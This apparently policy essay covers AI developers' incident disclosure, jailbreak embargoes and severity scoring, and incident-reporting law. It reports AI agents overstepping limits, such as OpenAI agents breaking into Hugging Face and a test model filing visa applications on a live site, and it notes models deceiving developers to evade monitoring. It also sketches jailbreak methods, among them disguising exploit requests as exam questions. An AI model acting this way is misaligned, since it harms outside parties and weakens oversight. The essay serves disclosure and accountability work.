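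The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention teaches six principles of crisis communication, the first two of which are "be first" and "be right". *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*, a summary of the principles, reconciles them by defining accuracy to include saying what officials do not yet know and what they are doing to find out. An official can therefore be both quick and accurate by saying "we don't know the source" on the first day.

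These rules come mostly from experience. According to WHO's *Emergencies* (2018), the organisation based its older manuals on expert opinion or on lessons from disasters such as the 2003 SARS outbreak, without systematically analysing the evidence. Its newer guidance draws on such an analysis, and WHO still wants accurate information to reach people "early, often". *Early COVID-19 Government Communication Is Associated With Reduced Interest* adds some evidence, linking early official communication about the virus to less interest in the QAnon conspiracy theory. Governments that spoke early may have differed in other ways, so the link doesn't prove that speaking early reduced interest.

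Software companies usually do something similar on a public status page during an outage. They first post that staff are investigating, and later report the cause and the repair. Anthropic's status notices in 2025 followed this pattern. The first post is almost impossible to get wrong, so nobody has to delay it for checking.

A status page works well for outages because customers already know something has broken and look for an explanation. Someone whose chatbot has become too flattering may notice nothing wrong and never visit the page. An early notice is more useful for faults like this, but it has to reach users directly.

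Early notices can also help the developer's staff find the fault. *V-CHIMERA*, a framework for responding to cyberattacks amid misinformation, treats public stories about an attack and the technical repair as affecting each other. Those stories influence whether users follow official guidance and whether they report suspicious activity soon enough for defenders to act on it. The same should be true when a model is faulty, since users who know that OpenAI or Google is looking for a fault can send in examples.

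### The cost of a wrong explanation

A retraction rarely undoes all the effects of the original claim. People often keep using information to understand an event after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. An explanation of the event's cause is probably harder to dislodge than an incidental detail, because it connects the other facts.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* gives some support for this. The experiment measured how firmly participants had built the original information into their picture of an event, and how much of it persisted after a retraction. Information that had been built in more firmly was more likely to persist among participants who learned early how credible the sources were, but the researchers found no such relationship among those who learned late. They had not expected this difference and doubt how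 far it generalises, so it can't be used to estimate how hard a company's notice would be to correct.

The effect is a reason to avoid silence as well as haste. If a developer waits, readers may get their first explanation from a journalist or an angry user, and the developer will then have to change their minds. Waiting helps only if the developer is likely to learn the truth before readers accept someone else's explanation.

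### A simple model of the delay

A simple mathematical model can illustrate how these costs balance, though nobody has measured its numbers. Suppose the developer has just intervened and is deciding how many hours, t, to wait before publishing a notice.

Expected cost = h·t + C·p0·e^(−kt)

Here h is the harm from each hour without a notice, and C is the harm from a retraction. The chance that a notice would be wrong is p0 if the developer publishes immediately, and it falls at a rate k as the developer's engineers learn more.

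Each extra hour of waiting adds h to the expected loss, but it also lowers the risk of a retraction, which reduces the expected loss by k·C·p0·e^(−kt) per hour. This reduction shrinks over time because less doubt remains. The developer should wait until it has fallen to h, which gives a best delay of (1/k)·ln(k·C·p0/h), or zero if that number is negative.

Suppose each hour of silence does 1 unit of harm, a retraction does 40, and k is 0.25, so that the chance of error falls by about 22% an hour. If the developer is only half sure of the cause, a notice that gives it has p0 = 0.5, and the best delay is about 6.4 hours, when the chance of error has fallen to 10%. A notice with only the statement "we have switched this feature off" might have p0 = 0.02, so the best delay is zero. With these numbers, the developer should immediately publish anything it is at least 90% sure of.

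The developer can therefore do better by announcing the intervention first and explaining its cause in a later message. If people who know about the intervention suffer only 0.2 units of harm an hour from not knowing its cause, the developer can investigate for longer before explaining it.

| Notice | h | p0 | k | Best delay | Chance of error by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | None | 2% |
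| Action and cause together | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.4 hours | 10% |
| Cause, after announcing the action | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.9 hours | 2% |
| Action and cause together, slow diagnosis | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | None | 50% |
| Cause, after announcing the action, slow diagnosis | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 32 hours | 10% |

With the faster diagnosis, a single notice has an expected loss of about 10.4 units, even when it is sent after the best possible delay. With two notices, the total expected loss is about 4.2 units, users hear about the intervention more than six hours sooner, and the eventual explanation is more reliable.

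The advantage is clearer when diagnosis is slow. If the developer insists on issuing only one notice, its best choice in the model is to publish immediately, even though its guess about the cause has only a 50% chance of being right, because waiting another hour reduces the risk of error too little to justify the silence. Few companies would want to do that. If the developer announces the action first, silence about the cause does less harm, and waiting 32 hours to explain it becomes the better choice. Real investigations can take much longer, as Anthropic's did for the Claude Code caching bug.

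The important distinction is between what the developer knows and what it is guessing, which doesn't quite match the distinction between action and cause. Google's forecast that Gemini's images of people would return "soon" was a guess, though it was neither an action nor a cause. Microsoft's claim that Tay's abusers had coordinated could also have waited for evidence. A developer can even misdescribe its own action. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, so on the first evening OpenAI could truthfully have said "we have begun to restore the earlier version", but "we have restored it" would have been false for many users.

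### What the model leaves out

Some attackers also read these notices. If a developer announces that it has restricted a model because of a jailbreak, people who had never heard of the jailbreak will start looking for it, and the announcement may tell them roughly where to look. The formula leaves out this risk. Including it would favour a delay when the repair is incomplete but will be finished within hours, because attackers will have less to exploit as the repair progresses. It would not do so when attackers already share the method openly, as Tay's did. A developer can also reduce the risk by announcing the restriction without describing the weakness.

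The model also assigns the same harm to every hour without a notice. In practice, the first hours matter most to someone about to act on a faulty medical answer, and the harm may increase sharply when a newspaper publishes the story. The harm also varies by reader. A company whose software has just stopped working needs to hear within minutes, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can probably wait until the next day.

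The harm from a retraction also varies. Withdrawing "we suspect the latest update" is much less embarrassing than withdrawing an accusation against users, so a developer can publish a tentative explanation sooner if the wording makes the uncertainty clear. A notice may also bring in reports that speed up the diagnosis, so k can depend on when the notice goes out, and the formula can understate the harm of waiting in silence. The developer has to meet any legal reporting deadline regardless of the formula's result.

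## What may a developer keep secret, and for how long?

A developer that announces a rollback or withdrawal within the hour can still withhold much about it, such as the prompts that got past its safeguards, the names of the people affected or a warning that it ignored before launch. Some of these secrets protect users or other people, while others protect only the company. Most become harder to justify over time.

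### Six reasons for withholding

| Reason | What secrecy protects, and from whom | When the reason expires |
|---|---|---|
| Attack details | Possible victims, from people who would copy the method | When a fix is in place or the method is already public |
| Privacy | Users' identities and conversations, from everyone else | Never for the public, but it never applied to the users themselves |
| Unfinished investigation | Readers, from a wrong explanation | When the developer has tested its explanation |
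| Legal liability | The company, from claimants and courts | Often not for years, until claims are settled or out of time |
| Commercial secrets | Designs and costs, from competitors | When competitors know them or they are obsolete |
| Embarrassment | The company's reputation, from its customers and the public | It was never a good reason |

Developers usually need to keep only a small part of an attack secret: the exact prompt and sometimes the answer it produced. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, AI safety researchers who have reported jailbreaks to developers, make a similar distinction in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. A developer could go further and say on the first day that a jailbreak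 exists and what kind of misuse it allows.

Privacy justifies leaving names out of a postmortem, but not hiding how many people a fault affected or failing to tell users that their conversations have leaked.

Of the reasons for secrecy, an unfinished investigation is the easiest to use for too long, because only the developer knows how far the investigation has got. A developer can limit the delay by saying when its next update will come, as Anthropic did before its September 2025 postmortem.

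Fear of lawsuits can stop a developer from even acknowledging a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies might avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Outsiders can't tell whether this was because of legal caution or because too few staff were reading reports. A company is entitled to keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but not to withhold facts needed by someone it has harmed.

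Commercial secrecy should rarely prevent a developer from issuing a notice. Someone who relied on a faulty model needs to know what it did wrong and between which dates, and the developer can tell them without describing how it built the model.

Companies seldom admit that they are keeping something secret to avoid embarrassment, so the other reasons they give need checking. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose any they find, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms do more for the company's reputation than for public safety. Anthropic could reasonably answer that an old jailbreak may still work on another company's model or, with a small change, on its own. That would justify hiding the prompt, but not how many serious jailbreaks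 the company had received or how long it took to fix them. One test is whether the company would keep the same fact secret if it were flattering. For example, a developer that advertises how many hours testers spent failing to break its model would struggle to justify keeping the number of successful attempts confidential.

### How embargoes work for software flaws

Software companies have dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated disclosure, which usually goes like this:

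1. A researcher reports a flaw privately, either to the company or to a coordinator. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988.
2. The company confirms the flaw, and the parties agree on an embargo, a period during which nobody publishes the details.
3. The company writes a fix. If other companies' products share the flaw, the coordinator tells them too.
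4. The company releases the fix, and it and the researcher publish a description.

Embargoes normally last weeks or a few months. CERT/CC has long used 45 days as its default, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, gives companies 90 days.

The researcher or coordinator can publish a flaw even if no fix exists. VPNCentral's *Malicious GGUF models could give attackers RCE on SGLang inference servers* describes a flaw in SGLang, a free program that many companies use to run AI models on their servers. CERT/CC received neither a reply nor a patch from SGLang's maintainers, and published the flaw with advice on reducing the risk. Publishing informed attackers as well as defenders, but a company that could extend an embargo by not answering would have little reason to answer.

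### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The embargo on a software flaw naturally ends when the company fixes the code. A jailbreak may never be fully fixed, because the same request can always be reworded. Anthropic's fix to Fable 5, made after the government-ordered withdrawal, blocked the reported technique in nearly all cases, but not every one.

Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks partly because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. They can both be right, since a developer may stop a known technique within days but still be unable to rule out a variant the next month. An embargo that lasts until the problem is solved could therefore last indefinitely, so a fixed end date is safer.

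A jailbreak found in one developer's model may also work on its rivals' models. If the developer publishes the jailbreak as soon as it has patched its own model, it exposes its rivals' users, but if it stays silent, its rivals don't know they need to patch. The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's bounty programme covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it may be unclear whether a researcher who signs such an agreement can warn a second company. They propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer at once, much as CERT/CC does for software. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

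Anthropic's newer programme is more open, though it pays nothing and covers only hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement. Researchers may also report the finding to other companies, and they can publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

A software company discloses a vulnerability partly to persuade customers to install the fix. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so its developer has less practical need to tell them about a flaw. An attack on software also usually stops working once everybody has the fix, while instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous long after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. A developer may therefore need to keep the output of a jailbreak secret permanently, even after it has told the public everything else.

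### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

How long a developer should wait before disclosing a jailbreak depends on how dangerous the jailbreak is, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government could not agree on that. On 30 June Anthropic outlined a way to grade jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. Anthropic then published a fuller draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

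To illustrate the draft's four criteria, suppose a researcher finds that a model writes working attack code for newly discovered flaws in office software when requests are disguised as exam questions.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | High, because no public tool writes such code and it would save experts weeks |
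| Breadth | One technique works on many tasks or targets | Medium, because it works on several kinds of flaw but doesn't help with later stages of an attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort | High, because it works on the first try and the code runs as written |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Zero, because it took months of specialist work and only the researcher and the developer know it |

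Adding the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick remedy, but may not lower it.

A jailbreak's severity rating can change without any change to the model. If someone posts the exam trick online, discoverability goes from zero to the maximum. If a year passes and every free chatbot can write the same code, capability gain falls to zero, and the draft rates the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been serious, but every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. The developer would then have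 little reason to keep the finding secret.

Because the grade includes discoverability, it can mislead readers of a public notice. A jailbreak scores lower while few people know about it, so a developer that persuades a researcher to keep quiet can truthfully report a lower grade. Readers could take that to mean that the model's safeguards held up. Publishing the four scores separately would prevent this misunderstanding.

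The draft scale would also have supported Anthropic in its dispute with the government. If weaker public models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic maintained, the finding would score nothing for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. Measuring against existing tools is sensible, since otherwise a developer would have to declare an emergency over information available through an ordinary search. But Anthropic began drafting the scale because of that dispute, so officials may want somebody else to do the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object more broadly that developers who assess their own failures have a reason to understate severity. They want a right of appeal to an independent expert, and they want companies to publish how often they overrule one.

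0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores how many companies a technique affects, which the CJS draft leaves out. The share of companies whose models the technique gets past counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, and the range of subjects it works on and the quality of the answers for 30% each. In the paper's worked example, a technique that defeats models from three of five companies and seven of ten models overall, on two of three subjects and with 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. If it defeated only one company's models and the other values stayed the same, it would score 5.95. The number of companies matters a good deal for secrecy because it determines how many developers need a warning before anyone publishes.

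The industry has not settled on a final scale for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. A jailbreak scale also can't help with most of the interventions that users have experienced, such as those over GPT-4o's flattery and Gemini's false historical pictures, because users got these outputs without a jailbreak.

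### Late disclosure at Anthropic and OpenAI

Attackers could not exploit the faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025, so Anthropic had no security reason to keep them secret. Anthropic still took five weeks to announce the earliest one.

- **5 August 2025.** A fault begins to affect some requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- **29 August.** A routine change in how Anthropic spreads work across its servers makes this fault much worse.
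- **2 and 4 September.** Anthropic reverses or repairs most of the faults.
- **9 September.** It announces two resolved problems on its status page.
- **17 September.** It publishes the postmortem and marks the incident as resolved.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises the three causes. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose worse responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Most of the delay therefore came from failing to detect the faults. A company can't disclose a fault it hasn't found, but Anthropic could have told users sooner that it was looking into their complaints.

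The notice of 9 September, which Willison (2025) reprinted, stated that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and had worsened from 29 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) put the share at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the share was much lower for most of the month. But Kellogg's *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025) explained that a session sent to the wrong server tended to keep going there, so a user could get poor answers repeatedly while Anthropic's average looked fine. The 16% figure was more useful to such a user than "a small percentage".

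Anthropic also declared the incident "resolved" slightly too early. A timeline by FAUN.dev shows that the fix for the routing fault reached customers of Amazon's cloud service on 18 September, a day after Anthropic closed the incident. The effect was probably slight, since the fault had affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud service, where the fix was completed on 16 September.

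Anthropic gave up some commercial secrecy in the postmortem, writing that it didn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure but that the scope and complexity of the faults justified it. It also addressed the suspicion that it was secretly lowering quality when its servers were busy, and said it never does this. Outsiders couldn't check the denial directly, but it was easier to believe because they could compare three specific, dated faults with what they had experienced. Willison (2025) was "really glad" to see so much detail. Kellogg also appreciated it but called it the minimum level of transparency and thought users were owed more.

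OpenAI waited until September 2026 to disclose incidents from June. A three-month embargo is not unusual for a software flaw, but its purpose is to protect people while the flaw is being fixed. Knowing about a model's unexpected behaviour often doesn't help an attacker. An unfinished investigation justifies withholding the cause of an incident, but not the fact that it happened. Readers can judge such a delay only if the developer publishes when it noticed and fixed each problem and why it waited to disclose it.

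### Cloudflare's 47-day wait

Cloudflare had a much better reason to wait. The company rents out access to other developers' models through a service called Workers AI, and for two weeks in 2026 one of them, the open-weight model GLM-5.3, sometimes gave customers text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) blames a wrong setting of its own that triggered a bug in SGLang. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains the sequence:

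1. Cloudflare let customers send prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the servers that read the prompts had working memory for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap and expected SGLang to reject anything longer with an error.
2. SGLang did reject the long prompts, but replaced each one internally with a one-token placeholder and let the request continue.
3. The servers that read prompts filled one page of memory for the placeholder. A separate group of servers, which wrote the answers, read all the pages reserved for the original prompt.
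4. The remaining pages still held pieces of earlier requests, so the customer received a fluent answer containing somebody else's text.

The leak occurred in 155 responses between 27 August and 9 September. Cloudflare's tests missed it because they checked speed and error codes, not what the answers contained. Gadi Evron, a security researcher at the company Knostic, reported the leak through Cloudflare's bounty programme, and Cloudflare fixed its own service on 9 September. Cloudflare and the SGLang team published separate accounts on 26 October, 47 days after the fix.

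Other companies were still running the faulty version of SGLang during those weeks. Attackers would have learned from a detailed notice in September that a very long prompt might bring back strangers' data from any of these companies. SGLang released the version that Cloudflare recommends on 19 October, which gave the companies a week to install it before the details came out. Cloudflare and the SGLang team published those details before some related corrections were ready, and these had to wait for a later version. Part of the bug had also been public since 6 July, when another user reported it on SGLang's site as a fault that produced gibberish. Apparently nobody had recognised it as a leak, and an early notice from Cloudflare could have helped an attacker do so.

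None of this was a reason not to tell the customers whose text had leaked. Cornelißen notes that it is unclear from Cloudflare's report whether the company told them. A private message saying that part of a request had appeared in another customer's answer would have revealed nothing about long prompts or SGLang. Cloudflare may not have been able to work out whose text was in each response, but it could have written to everyone who used the model in those two weeks.

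Its public notice on 9 September was also unhelpful, if it concerned the same event. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026) records a status message about "increased Workers AI errors" with GLM-5.3 during an incident of about six hours. The timing suggests that the repair caused the errors, but a customer would have read the message as a report of an ordinary outage. Cloudflare could have kept the same secret without misleading anyone by writing, "We have interrupted GLM-5.3 to fix a security problem and will publish details when other operators have had time to update."

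### Should developers announce every change?

An emergency intervention is only one of the many changes a developer makes to a model. The developer could avoid arguments about which changes deserve a notice by listing every change.

The main argument for publishing a dated entry for every change is that nobody can reliably predict which changes will matter. Anthropic's change of 29 August was routine, and hardly anyone would have thought it worth mentioning, but it helped send up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Users who noticed a decline that weekend could have suggested a cause if they'd had a dated entry to look up.

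Users also become suspicious when companies don't disclose changes. In *Smaller, faster, safer*, a forum discussion posted by ascorbic, one user suspected that some companies advertise a model at full quality while secretly compressing its working memory, which saves money but can make answers worse. The user welcomed Cloudflare's openness about doing this, but criticised its tests for including too little programming. A company that announces its changes gets more of this specific criticism, but it can respond to it. When companies announce nothing, users can blame any bad answer on a hidden change, and an honest company has no record to show them.

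The objections are mostly practical. Claude Code can change dozens of times in a month, and a customer who received an email each time would soon stop opening them and miss one about a leak. Writing entries takes time that engineers may need for repairs. A full list could also help attackers by showing them when a developer had adjusted a filter, so they could test it while it was new.

A public log would meet most of these objections, because it doesn't interrupt anyone. Each entry could be one line with the date, the product and the kind of change, and the developer could save direct messages for changes that affect people's work or safety. Entries about safeguards could be vague at first and say when the full description will be published. Developers should always log emergency interventions, because they have already judged the fault harmful enough to act on. The only good reason to delay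 such an entry is that even a vague one would help an attacker before the repair is finished, and that will seldom be true for more than a few days.

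## What must developers report by law?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers to report to officials, mostly in confidence and mostly after serious harm or a grave danger. None of them requires developers to keep a public log of changes to their models. As of early December 2026, some of these laws are not yet in force.

| Law | Trigger | Who must hear, and by when | Maximum penalty | Public? |
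|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20: high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements | Distributors and, where applicable, business users; also authorities if the system poses a risk. The provider must act immediately | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems (from December 2027) | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | Authorities, within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Largely left to national law | No |
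| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No |
| California SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No, but anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
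| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, but anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, but anonymised yearly totals by 2029 |

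In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### The European rules

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended for uses such as hiring, credit scoring or education, or if it is a safety component of certain products. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that doesn't comply, and tell the businesses further along the supply chain. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. But a general chatbot is usually not high-risk, so the duty would not cover most of the interventions described so far.

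An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the EU's rules for high-risk AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The regulation also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

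The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act describes as carrying systemic risk, must already report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

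The Act sets no deadline in days for these developers. The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives signatories 2 days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe what they did in response, so the report would include a rollback, but a rollback alone would not trigger a report.

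### Three nearly identical state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
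- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

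New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four definitions almost word for word. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers the incident, while the 72-hour deadline in the other two states can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. All three states allow amended reports, so a developer can file before it knows the cause. The fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers have to report too.

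In practice, the threshold for mandatory reporting is high. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI points out that the public has learned of such incidents only from researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and the companies that the agents breached.

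In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and correct them, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The Force was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's live website. The Force called the requirement mandatory, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

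Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Force then asked a senior defence official to design the reporting process, and that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

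### An invented rollback for flattery

Suppose a California developer with $2 billion in revenue updates its chatbot on a Monday. By Wednesday, users are posting conversations in which the chatbot praises hopeless business plans and agrees with every suspicion users have about their relatives. On Thursday, the developer restores the earlier version. Ten million people have used the faulty version, and nobody has identified an injury or a loss.

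The developer does not have to file an incident report under any of the three state laws, because the chatbot misled its users, not its developer, and nobody was hurt. The developer also has no serious incident to report to the AI Office, because there was no death, serious harm or breach of fundamental rights.

State law requires a public document when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Restoring an earlier model probably counts as neither. The faulty update may have needed such a document when it was released, but SB 53 leaves each large developer to describe in its own safety framework how it decides that a change is substantial. The EU AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build on their models. This might mean recording the change of version, but the Act sets no deadline for telling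 those companies about a rollback. Under these laws, the developer could roll back the model without announcing it.

Now suppose that one user stopped taking medication with the chatbot's encouragement and ended up in hospital. If the developer learns of this and the model contributed to it, the developer must report a serious incident in Europe, within 15 days if it follows the code. One hospital admission is far below California's threshold of 50, so the developer would have to report it there only if officials accept that flattery amounts to losing control of a model, a phrase that SB 53 does not define. The European report would go to the AI Office, not to the chatbot's other users.

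Some older laws require companies to inform users. For example, the EU's data protection regulation requires a company to tell people without undue delay if a leak of their personal data puts them at high risk. This duty could apply when a fault shows one customer's text to another, but not when a model flatters users.

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content comes closest to a duty triggered by the change itself. A company that modifies a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract must tell consumers clearly, and in advance if the change makes the service noticeably worse for them. A developer could reasonably argue that a rollback only restores the service people signed up for, but that argument would be harder to make for a six-month feature pause.

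### What recall law requires

In the United States, a car maker that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, and must then mail a letter to owners within 60 days. Regulations require the letter to explain the defect, the danger, the free repair and how to complain to NHTSA if the repair doesn't happen. If no repair exists yet, the manufacturer must still write to owners, then send a second letter when it has one. It must also report to NHTSA each quarter how many vehicles it has repaired.

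For other consumer goods, companies must report to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a possible substantial hazard. European rules are stricter about wording. Since December 2024, EU recall notices have had to describe the hazard without downplaying it, either with terms such as "voluntary", "precautionary" or "in rare situations" or by mentioning that nobody has reported an accident. It is debatable whether the regulation covers stand-alone software. If it covered chatbots, Microsoft's assurance in 2023 that most people wouldn't encounter Bing's problem and Anthropic's use of "small percentage" in 2025 would both be hard to defend.

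Even with these rules, many owners don't respond to recalls. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that manufacturers had repaired about 65% of recalled vehicles on average. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gave a similar overall figure for consumer goods at a workshop in 2017, but most of the corrected products were still in warehouses and shops. For products already in people's homes, the figure was about 6%. Owners may have thrown away a cheap product, such as a toaster, or never have heard of the recall.

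A rollback avoids most of this problem, since users have nothing to install. The completion rate would therefore be close to 100% and almost useless to a regulator. The remaining harm comes from what people did with the model's answers, such as stopping a medicine or putting faulty code into a product. A more useful figure would be the share of affected users who saw a message about the fault. Developers could collect it far more easily than a toaster company can, because most of their users have accounts.

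Developers can follow other parts of recall law with little change. They can identify the affected version and the dates of use, state the danger plainly, write to people directly and send a second notice when they know more. The requirement to offer a free repair matters less, since users already have the repair, though a business that paid for faulty answers might want its money back.

Carmakers must report safety defects even when they can fix them remotely. In September 2021 Tesla sent its cars a software update that helped them recognise the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, and did not file a recall. The next month NHTSA told the company that a remote update which fixes a safety defect still requires a recall notice. When Tesla changed its Autopilot software in about two million cars in December 2023, it filed a recall, although owners received the update over the air. The law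 applies to defects that pose an unreasonable risk, so it can require a notice before anyone crashes. A similar rule for AI models would require a report in the hospital case sooner than any of the state laws do, but it might not cover the harmless version of the flattery.

### Misleading statements and the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer protection law applies to what a developer chooses to say, including in a rollback notice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A company that told users it had removed a dangerous fault, while knowing the restored version had the same fault, could face FTC action even if no catastrophe occurred. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but only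 about catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its safety framework, and it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, amid scrutiny of incidents previously unknown to the public. On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, which would let investigators compare what a company knew with what it advertised. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. The subpoenas are requests for evidence, and the FTC has not shown that either company misled anyone.

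State attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day under consumer protection laws. They allege that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Does liability make developers say less?

A company's lawyers have reason to prefer a short notice, because plaintiffs can quote whatever it contains. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs in US federal courts generally can't use a later repair to prove that the product was defective or the company negligent, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule should cover a rollback but may not cover a postmortem, because courts have often treated an investigation as separate from the repair that follows it. At first sight, then, a developer takes less legal risk if it rolls back the model and says nothing than if it also explains what it missed.

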